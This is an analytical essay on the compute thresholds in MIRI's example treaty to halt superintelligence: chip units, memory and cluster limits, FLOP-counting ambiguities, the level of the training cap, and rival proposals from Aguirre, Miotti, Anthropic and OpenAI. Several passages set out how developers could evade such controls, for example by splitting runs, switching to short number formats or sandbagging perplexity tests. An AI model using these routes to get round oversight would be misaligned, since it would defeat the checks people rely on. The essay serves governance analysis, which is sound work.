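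The book-site draft had no memory limit. Scher and colleagues say they included one to prevent illicit distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over several small clusters, each below the limit. A machine with little memory is less useful for this because it can hold less of a large model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, slightly more than the memory limit. Training needs further memory for intermediate results.

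For chips with more memory than the H100, this test can be much stricter than the speed test. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes. Ten of them compare with the two limits as follows:

- speed: 10 × 15,832 = 158,320 TPP, or 63% of the limit of 253,184;
- memory: 10 × 141 = 1,410 gigabytes, or 110% of the limit of 1,280.

Ten H200s therefore need a declared site even though they are only as fast as ten H100s. Nine hold 1,269 gigabytes, just under the limit. The MI325X has 256 gigabytes, so five hold exactly 1,280, which the draft allows because it covers only larger totals. Six would be a covered cluster, though it would take thirteen if only speed counted. The familiar description of the limit as "16 H100s" is accurate for H100s but overstates how many chips like these it allows.

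The draft also has to say when separate machines count as one cluster. It names three conditions, any of which is enough:

- the chips are physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between the machines (the rate at which they can exchange data) exceeds 25 gigabits per second;
- the machines work together on a task over a network.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, and they do not want ordinary people to break the rules by accident. It is slow for AI hardware. Introl lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, about 1,500 times as fast.

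The 25-gigabit bandwidth limit applies to the sum of the connections between machines. Four machines in a ring, with a 10-gigabit connection between each pair of neighbours, have 40 gigabits in total and so count as a cluster. Machines with much slower connections also count if they share a task, so the limit matters mainly for machines that could work together but can't be proven to be doing so.

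The draft needs to define when chips count as being in the same place. One of its examples of a covered cluster is three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". If sharing a building is enough, seventeen researchers in one building who each keep a single, unconnected H100 would have a covered cluster. A stricter reading would include even chips in different places, because the text applies to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. This is presumably not the intent, since another article lets smaller groups of chips stay undeclared as long as nobody aggregates or networks them into a covered cluster. That condition should be in the definition itself.

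### Why speed comes before memory

Scher and colleagues explain their choice of unit in two sentences. They say the most relevant measure is how quickly a chip performs operations, and that the H100 is a suitable yardstick that others have already used. They accept that high-bandwidth memory and other features are important for training but say, without offering measurements, that "overall, these matter less than the number of operations per second".

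US policy has moved towards measuring chips by both TPP and memory bandwidth. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that made it easier to get a licence to export certain chips to China, provided that exporters meet a list of conditions. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a commentary from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that higher memory bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. It also helps with "mixture of experts" designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

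The MIRI draft's memory test measures how much data a chip's memory can hold, while BIS limits how quickly data can move in and out. The draft therefore treats two chips with the same TPP and the same number of gigabytes as equal, even if one spends far more of its time waiting for data.

There is still a good argument for ranking speed first. Better memory helps a chip get closer to its maximum speed but cannot raise that maximum. The draft limits the number of operations used in training, so maximum speed multiplied by time gives the most that an undeclared cluster could do towards that limit. Scher and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that limiting operations per second would make an illegal training run infeasibly slow on unmonitored hardware. The argument supports using speed to set a worst-case limit, but it is a poor reason for treating two chips of equal speed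 as equally useful to a developer.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The draft has a separate rule for the operations themselves. A developer counts them either as equivalent 16-bit operations or as the total in whatever format the chips used, and takes the higher figure. The text does not say how to convert one format into another. If the conversion follows bit length, as TPP does, the rule comes to this:

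**counted FLOP = operations performed × (bit length ÷ 16), or operations performed, whichever is higher**

A training run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations in 8-bit format is illegal under the training cap of 10^24. The run converts to only 7.5 × 10^23 operations at 16 bits, but the higher of the two totals counts, so converting from a shorter format does not bring a run under the cap.

A run of 2 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit format is equivalent to 4 × 10^23 operations in 16-bit format, at two 16-bit operations for each 32-bit one, so it may go ahead with the inspectors' approval. However, somebody could reasonably convert by the time the work takes on an H100, which is nearly 15 times faster with 16-bit numbers on its matrix units than with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose units. The same run would then count as about 3 × 10^24, three times the cap. Few developers would train a large model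 this way, but the draft leaves out the conversion rule, which can determine whether a run is allowed.

Several other choices are open:

- A chip may multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. For TPP, BIS settles the matter by looking only at the numbers entering the multiplication. The draft's rule for training says nothing about it. If the additions counted as 32-bit operations, each multiply-accumulate step would count as three operations instead of two.
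- Developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass through the model raises the cost from six operations per parameter and token to eight. The words "mathematical operations done" suggest that the extra work counts, but the shortcut formula leaves it out.
- Chips can skip multiplications by zero. The draft excludes the resulting extra speed from a chip's rating but does not say whether the skipped operations belong in a training total.
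- Some chips train or run models with integers, which are not floating-point numbers. BIS counts integer operations towards TPP. The draft's rule speaks of floating-point operations and then of mathematical operations in general.

None of these questions is hard to settle, and most change the total by a factor of two or less. But the answers would matter a lot to a developer whose planned run was close to the cap, and inspectors from two rival governments might prefer different ones.

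### What makes a run

The draft's definition of a training run covers any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Gradient-based methods, the usual kind, calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the model's errors. The wider wording is meant to cover other methods. The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its attempts), self-play (in which a model learns by competing against itself) and, if they update parameters, large searches for the best training settings.

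If the draft did not include searches, a developer who tried a hundred settings, using 2 × 10^22 operations for each, could claim to have done a hundred small runs. Because the draft includes them, the whole search can count as one process of 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the cap.

The definition is less clear about training in stages. Suppose a company takes a model from before the treaty and trains it further with 9 × 10^22 operations once a month for ten months. Each run is below the post-training limit of 10^23, but together they come to 9 × 10^23, nine times that limit, and the text has no rule for adding them up. Since each run is above 10^22, it would need the inspectors' approval, and they could refuse the second or the third. That protection depends on their judgment, though, and the numerical limit was meant to avoid arguments over judgment.

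Erben and colleagues' proposal for the EU handles this better because it counts the total training compute for each deployed model, however many stages the training took. The MIRI draft could adopt a similar running total for each model. The total would have to start at zero for models that predate the treaty, since many of them are already far above the cap.

### DeepSeek-V3, counted in two ways

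DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test of the counting rule because its developer published the figures that both methods of estimation need.

The model is a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut formula from the model's size gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

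This agrees with Scher and colleagues' figure of 3 × 10^24. An inspector who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, eighteen times the correct figure.

For the hardware method, DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Its maximum speeds in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic are the same as the H100's. At the 50% utilization that Scher and colleagues assume, the calculation is:

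- with the 16-bit speed: 2.66 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP;
- with the 8-bit speed: 2.66 million × 3,600 seconds × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

The larger figure seems to be the right one because DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit format, but it is almost three times the 3.3 × 10^24 operations estimated from the model's size. The two differ probably because the chips ran well below half their maximum speed. To match the estimate from the model's size, they would have had to average about 35% of their 16-bit maximum, or 17% of their 8-bit maximum. The 8-bit percentage is just below the usual range of 20% to 60%, which dates from before 8-bit training of large models was common.

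To use the hardware method, an inspector therefore needs more than a list of chips and hours. The inspector must also know the number format and have a realistic utilization figure for it, and many runs mix formats. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether DeepSeek-V3 is legal, because every estimate is above the cap. But if a developer put a run at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, an inspector who assumed 50% of the 8-bit maximum might calculate 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and call the run illegal.

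### The two rules treat short formats differently

The draft weights a chip's speed by bit length but counts operations in formats of 16 bits or fewer at full value, so the number of counted operations per second in one H100-equivalent varies with the format. The table shows an idealised chip with a TPP of exactly 15,824 in every format. The actual H100's matrix units do not support formats below 8 bits, and its general-purpose 32-bit speed is much lower than the table gives.

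| Format | Speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Operations counted towards the training limits, trillion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 494.5 | 15,824 | 989 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 | 989 |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 15,824 | 1,978 |
| 4-bit | 3,956 | 15,824 | 3,956 |

The chip's size in the register is the same in every row, but under the training rule it can perform twice as many operations in 8-bit format as in 16-bit format, and four times as many in 4-bit format. An undeclared cluster of a given size would therefore reach the training cap sooner if it used a format with fewer bits.

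Scher and colleagues do not explain the difference, but each rule makes sense for its own purpose. Weighting by bit length lets a regulator compare chips that perform best in different formats, and it matches existing export law. For training, a discount on short formats would encourage evasion. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its training and still produced a model near the state of the art, so an 8-bit operation can evidently contribute much more than half as much to training as a 16-bit one. If it counted as half, developers could switch to 8-bit arithmetic and run twice as many operations under the cap with little loss of quality.

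To make the two rules match, a drafter would do better to change the chip unit than the training rule. The unit could rate each chip by the most operations per second it can perform in any format that developers use for training. Epoch's 8-bit unit is close to this and would work until 4-bit training became common. But rating chips this way would break the link with TPP, and a regulator would have to decide which formats developers use for training. Alternatively, the drafter could keep TPP and set a cluster limit low enough to be safe even if developers train in the shortest usable format.

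### Units in the other drafts

The book-site draft has the same mismatch because it uses the same counting rule and nearly the same chip unit. Aguirre's full essay proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running a model, and includes an appendix on accounting for computation. The Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of its outline gives no figure for the threshold, so these questions do not yet arise there.

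Miotti's treaty is harder to apply because it has no unit for adding up chips and no rule for converting other formats into the 32-bit operations it counts. Counting in 32 bits was already unusual in 2023, when developers did most of their training in 16 bits. If every operation counts as one, whatever its length, DeepSeek-V3, for example, took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Miotti's ban at 10^24 applies to it. If an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one, and all the training was in 8 bits, the total is about 8 × 10^23, and the model would be legal, subject only to the safeguards that Miotti requires of smaller systems.

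## Setting the training cap

The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI defends the 10^24 and 10^22 figures in a post on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. It calls them its "current best guess" and says that adopting them would be a gamble. For the cap to work, 10^24 FLOP has to be too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins.

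Inspectors would probably restrict monitored runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. But nobody would check runs below the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could use a method that researchers had found illegally after the agreement began. MIRI acknowledges that it is also betting that no such method will produce superintelligence with so little computation.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP looks fairly safe for the training methods of 2025. By the middle of that year, developers had trained dozens of models with more compute than that, and none was superintelligent. But nobody has tested 10^24 FLOP with the methods available when the treaty takes effect, or with ideas that were public in 2025 but untried at that scale.

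### Why scaling laws do not supply a number

Nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous capability. This is MIRI's main reason for not setting the cap the obvious way, by finding the amount at which danger begins and staying well below it.

Scaling laws are the best-known forecasting tool. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted text it had not seen before. They used a score called cross-entropy loss. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss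 of 0.69. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss fell smoothly as training computation rose, roughly as

**loss ∝ (training FLOP)^−0.05**

On this curve, ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much reduces it by about 29%. Companies use such curves to predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

A treaty drafter needs to know what a model will be able to do, which its loss does not show. The loss curve has no bend at the point where a model becomes able to help design a pathogen or run a research programme. MIRI mentions two attempts to connect loss or computation with ability. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used indistinguishability, or how hard it is to tell a model's writing from a person's. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) related training computation to scores on standard tests. But a drafter who relies on test scores must show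 that they reflect ability in real work, which MIRI describes as notoriously difficult.

Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are now improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible once a halt had effectively stopped this progress. Negotiators would therefore have to choose the cap before anyone could calculate it.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a year after MIRI's draft, provides evidence for the first of these points. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models when predicting its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which is 8% lower. A later model scored about 0.76, 16% lower than GPT-4, and began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.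 He writes that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more to emerge at about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

### Caution, delay and the cost of a low cap

Given this uncertainty, MIRI proposes starting with a low cap. It compares setting the cap to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. If the cap is too low, people lose useful technology until governments raise it, but a cap that is too high might allow an irreversible catastrophe. Scher and colleagues add that accepting even a 10% chance of human extinction would be wholly inconsistent with how governments treat nuclear power and other hazards.

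The argument supports a low cap, but it would support 10^23 or 10^22 just as well. If we have almost no idea how much training compute is dangerous, the cap should be zero, which MIRI does not propose. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and says that a very low cap would waste a huge amount of value. Its cap of 10^24 is a compromise between that risk and the lost value, neither of which MIRI has measured. Its strongest evidence is that larger models have already existed without catastrophe, and it could have relied on this more openly.

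Two features of the drafts make a low cap less restrictive. First, MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around a million dollars, so the law would still allow the projects that most universities and small companies can afford. Second, *Article IV* of the book-site draft allows exceptions by a two-thirds vote of the executive council. However, a great many organisations could also afford to break the cap if reaching it costs only a million dollars.

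MIRI also allows for the agreement taking effect one to two years after it wrote the post, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A model trained at the cap in 2027 would therefore be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained at the cap in 2025. This is a good reason to set the cap lower than one would for immediate use, but MIRI does not say how much lower. Negotiators meeting in 2027 could not tell from the post whether 10^24 already allows for the delay or whether they should reduce it.

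The right cap also depends on the treaty's purpose. MIRI points out that someone worried about job losses might want to stop every model more capable than those trained before the agreement, because even small improvements could affect employment. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems. It hopes such systems lie above the current frontier but does not know how far above, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. A government that shared this aim but was more confident that superintelligence was far off could reasonably choose a higher cap.

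The lower threshold has a more practical purpose. MIRI wants hobbyists, ordinary users and people doing other kinds of computing to be able to work without accidentally breaking the rules. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes an H100 about eight months and would take most consumer machines roughly two to six years, so few people would do one by mistake. This shows that the threshold is high enough to avoid affecting ordinary users, but not that it is low enough to catch every dangerous run, which is MIRI's second gamble.

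### The separate limit on post-training

*Article IV* bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, without giving a reason for the tenfold difference. MIRI's post argues for the other two figures but doesn't argue separately for the post-training limit.

The limit keeps the owners of existing models from making them much more capable. It is probably below 10^24 because a single limit of 10^24 would let an owner put nearly that much further training into a model that was already close to the frontier. Such a model has already learned a great deal, so each operation of further training may add more dangerous ability than it would in a new model. Heim and Koessler's figures for the gains from enhancements after pre-training also support this.

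DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, by further training DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, which leaves about 7 × 10^23 for the further training, seven times the limit. Both totals are approximate and the difference between them is even less certain, but it suggests that the draft would have prevented DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1.

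Because the limit is a fixed number, it restricts some models more than others. It equals about 3% of the original training compute for V3, but less than 0.3% for Llama 3.1 405B. Since fine-tuning usually takes around 1%, Llama's owner could do only about a quarter of the usual amount. A percentage limit would restrict models more evenly, but it would give the largest allowance to the owners of the models trained with the most compute. The fixed number is the better choice for a treaty meant to stop the most capable systems from advancing. However, it could just as well be 3 × 10^22 or 3 × 10^23, and neither *Article IV* nor the post gives negotiators a basis for choosing.

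### Reasons for higher, lower and two-tier limits

Miotti proposed the same upper figure two years before MIRI, with a lower threshold of 10^21. Neither his introduction nor his articles explain how he arrived at these numbers, and MIRI calls its own number a guess, so the match between their upper figures should not count as independent confirmation. Miotti calls both of his thresholds "imperfect proxies" for capability and expects states to lower them as algorithms improve. He also lets each state add rules based on other measures, such as test scores, parameter count or particular dangerous abilities.

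His two tiers let regulators act on systems that are worrying but not yet forbidden. But he does not explain why the upper threshold should be a thousand times the lower one, when in the MIRI draft it is a hundred times.

Aguirre proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than the other two caps, which fits his aim of leaving room for useful AI tools. It would allow a developer to use 26 times as much computation as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

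In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that companies were on course to increase their computation by orders of magnitude within several years. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would interrupt that growth without making existing models illegal, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach it in under eight months. If MIRI is right that nobody knows where the danger begins, Aguirre's cap is riskier than MIRI's. He relies on strict liability, and on safety guarantees for the most capable systems, to address the risks from models the cap allows.

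The Existential Risk Observatory's announcement gives no exact figure for its threshold. An exact figure is less necessary here because the threshold would trigger audits instead of a ban.

### Laws that set thresholds ten and a hundred times higher

One reader of MIRI's post objected that its cap of 10^24 is far below what current regulators consider risky. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and the reader says California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" at 10^26, including fine-tuning. Politicians might therefore dismiss MIRI's cap as too extreme. The reader also suspected that regulators had based their numbers on political feasibility rather than an analysis of safety.

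MIRI accepted that suspicion in its reply, saying that the post had concentrated on safety analysis and that it hoped current regulators would find it useful too. This is a fair answer to the charge of being out of step, but it claims rather a lot for the analysis. MIRI has shown why setting the cap too high would be worse than setting it too low, but not that models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP are dangerous. It believed that the larger models that existed when it wrote were not dangerous.

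The EU law imposes extra duties at its threshold and SB 53 is a transparency law, but neither bans anything at its threshold, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a third approach, which the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2026. The rules would apply to developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators, and a government agency could block a model that posed unacceptable risk.

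| Training FLOP | Rule or proposal | What follows above it | Multiple of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Approval and monitoring | 1/100 |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft, post-training only | Ban | 1/10 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Ban | 1 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | 10 |
| 10^25, plus a revenue or spending test | Anthropic's proposal | Audits and disclosure; an agency may block the model | 10 |
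| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency duties | 100 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban | 1,000 |

Aguirre's cap could supplement the existing laws, with duties beginning at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and a ban at 10^27. MIRI's cap would largely replace them, because without an exemption no new model could use enough training compute to reach the European or Californian threshold.

Anthropic's financial tests would exempt a small company with a very large model, such as a start-up that used 10^26 FLOP but earned and spent less than the two thresholds. This exemption makes sense in a law meant to spare small firms expensive paperwork, but it would leave a gap in a treaty against superintelligence, since low revenue does not make a developer's system safer. Anthropic also wants to review its criteria every year and eventually replace computation with measures of capability, because it expects dangerous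 models to need less computation over time.

### Whether the cap should follow what inspectors can enforce

Another reader of the post thought someone might be able to build a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which is 27 hours on one H100 by the reader's estimate. Policing computation on that scale would be very impractical, so the reader wanted a plan that did not require it.

MIRI did consider practicality in the post, but decided not to give it much weight. It accepts that a higher cap would be easier to enforce: 100,000 chips performing a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips performing one of 10^24. How much protection its limits provide depends on how much computation a superintelligence would require:

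- **More than 10^24 FLOP:** the run is illegal, and inspectors have a clear rule to enforce.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP:** the run needs approval, so safety depends on the list of permitted algorithms and on inspectors recognising the danger.
- **Less than 10^22 FLOP:** no training limit applies, and the draft relies on its restrictions on research to keep anyone from discovering the method.

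The reader's case falls in the last group, where a stricter cap would achieve almost nothing. If the necessary methods were already public, restrictions on research would not help much either, because governments cannot make people forget them. A treaty therefore needs more than a cap. The objection does not justify raising the cap to make inspection easier, since the ease of detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP has no bearing on how dangerous the resulting model would be. Detectability does set a lower bound, because a cap below what anyone can detect would restrain only the people who meant to comply anyway.

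### Whether frontier models were still safe in 2026

MIRI's case rests partly on its judgment that the frontier models of the time were not yet "dangerous in the relevant sense". It qualified this judgment by noting that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and that there was anecdotal evidence of AI speeding up research inside the companies.

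Developers' statements from 2026 make the judgment harder to maintain. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that his company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown real risks to critical infrastructure, the financial sector and national security. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Pachocki reported that "transformative capabilities" had emerged in cybersecurity as well as in mathematics. These companies have commercial and political reasons to stress the power of their products, but also reasons to play down the dangers.

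Evidence on automated research has also become firmer. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Amodei said at the end of that month that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, but might be able to "in the near future".

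MIRI's premise therefore still holds if the danger is superintelligence or fully automated AI research. It no longer clearly holds for catastrophic risk in general, and the draft needs it to hold for both. The agreement would let existing models keep running on the assumption that they are safe. If the latest of those models already pose a serious risk to infrastructure, a ban on larger training runs would not reduce that risk. Negotiators would need a separate rule for the most capable existing systems, or an earlier cut-off date.

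In 2025 MIRI could set the cap well below the training compute of frontier models. By late 2026 the better reference point was the largest scale at which models trained with the newest methods remained harmless. That scale might still be above 10^24 FLOP, but results from older models cannot establish this.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction error

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that are not based on operation counts. Pachocki's essay recommends using perplexity, which is e^loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, and a loss of 0.99 gives about 2.7, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

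He suggests that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a definite milestone. One example he gives is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He links the limit to monitoring because he expects current methods of checking models to get worse as perplexity falls.

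On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, followed with *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, A News reported, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it presented the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. The post proposes industry standards, not a draft treaty. It gives no figure for the limit and leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

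Perplexity does have one large advantage over a FLOP cap because it reflects algorithmic progress. When a better algorithm lets a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls but the operation count doesn't change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. It also quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity better than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

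However, it has a serious weakness as a common measure because companies cannot easily compare their scores. They train on different data and test on different texts, and OpenAI's published figures come from its private code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, points out that outsiders cannot verify those figures.

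How a developer divides text into tokens also changes the score. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 240 each. If one company's software divides the page into 300 tokens and the other's into 240, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is more than twice the one Pachocki reports between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

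Pachocki himself lists other difficulties. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could produce a much more capable system while staying within the limit. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also has a minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows what it is. Near that minimum, a model's perplexity could fall very slightly while its ability increased a lot.

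A treaty between rivals must also guard against cheating. Under a perplexity limit, a developer benefits from a bad score, and could get one by leaving the kind of text inspectors planned to use out of the training data, or by giving them a version of the model altered to predict poorly. A FLOP cap has measurement problems too, but inspectors can at least check it against the chips used and how long they ran.

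### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, outlines five principles for legislation. Four are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies and a way to pace progress at the frontier. The other is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, for which Amodei prefers a waiting period. A company would have to wait a set number of days after completing a frontier model before using it to make future frontier models more capable. According to The Straits Times, he recommends 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself and may lengthen this later.

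The rule would have little effect at present and much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. If each new model takes 180 days to develop with the help of the last one, a 60-day wait extends the cycle to 240 days, an increase of a third. If AI shortened development to ten days, the same wait would make the cycle 70 days, seven times as long. Anthropic's 14-day wait would extend the ten-day cycle to only 24 days.

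Setting a waiting period doesn't require estimating how many operations are dangerous, which is the main difficulty with a training cap. But a waiting period limits only how often one generation of models can help build the next, not how large or capable each generation is, so a company could pass any level given enough time. Companies could presumably also keep using older models for research during the wait. Checking compliance would require seeing how a company uses its models internally, which the embedded evaluators might be able to do.

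Amodei's outline is a basis for legislation, not a draft treaty, and he rejects the kind of halt that MIRI wants. He thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, citing the MIRI draft as one example. If China refused, he would have the United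 States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

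## Setting the cluster size that must be registered

A training cap restrains only developers whom somebody is watching, and inspectors cannot watch every computer. A treaty therefore needs a second number: the largest cluster that an owner may keep without declaring it. That cluster has to be so slow that reaching the cap with it would take impractically long. Rearranging the operations formula gives the largest size a drafter can allow:

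**largest undeclared cluster = cap ÷ (speed per chip × utilization × shortest acceptable time)**

The MIRI draft sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization. At that rate, the chips would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which defends the cap, calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and says that somebody might detect it. Large training runs usually take two to four months.

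The formula does not require a waiting time of two years. If negotiators wanted a cluster to take five years to reach the cap, they could allow only six chips, and for ten years only three. Since MIRI is prepared for a halt that lasts decades, two years looks short. But the cap of 10^24 FLOP leaves some margin, because MIRI expects a dangerous system to need more compute than that. A developer who needed ten times the cap would have to run sixteen chips for twenty years.

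The table gives times for three cluster sizes and three number formats, all at 50% utilization. Scher and colleagues published the 8-bit times to reach 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP for 16 and 100 chips. The other times extend their arithmetic and are not in their paper.

| H100-equivalents | Format | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16-bit | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
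| 8 | 8-bit | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 8 | 4-bit | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16 | 16-bit | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 8-bit | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 16 | 4-bit | 3.7 days | 37 days | 1 year |
| 100 | 16-bit | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 100 | 8-bit | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 100 | 4-bit | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |

The 4-bit rows are for chips with the same total TPP that, unlike the H100, have 4-bit matrix units. If developers learn to train well in 4-bit format, the two years shrink to one with a cluster of the same size.

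Utilization matters as much as the number format. DeepSeek's chips seem to have averaged about 17% of their maximum 8-bit speed while training DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need almost six years to reach the cap. At 60%, the top of the usual range, they would need 20 months. MIRI's two-year estimate is therefore cautious for 8-bit training, as an estimate used in a treaty should be.

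### The limits that sixteen chips can reach

Sixteen H100s are slow to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP, but they pass the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues accept that people could get that far on undeclared chips. To ensure that unregistered hardware needed two years to reach 10^22 FLOP, a treaty would have to require registration of anything faster than about a sixth of an H100, which by MIRI's own comparison is within the range of ordinary consumer PCs. Registration therefore cannot enforce the lower threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the draft depends on developers seeking approval, or on somebody reporting those who don't.

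The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP falls between the other two thresholds. Sixteen H100s reach it in 73 days, an ordinary length for a training run. Scher and colleagues compare their cluster size with the other two thresholds but not with this one, even though this limit is what keeps existing models from becoming much more capable. The memory test would make further training harder for the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but would do less to prevent it for smaller ones. If the drafters wanted a two-year delay for the post-training limit as well, they would have to lower the cluster limit to between one and two chips.

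### Cost and the effect on individuals

MIRI also wants to avoid burdening ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues say that nobody would exceed the threshold by having a few old gaming consoles at home. They also think training at this scale probably poses minimal risk, provided that the treaty's restrictions on AI research hold.

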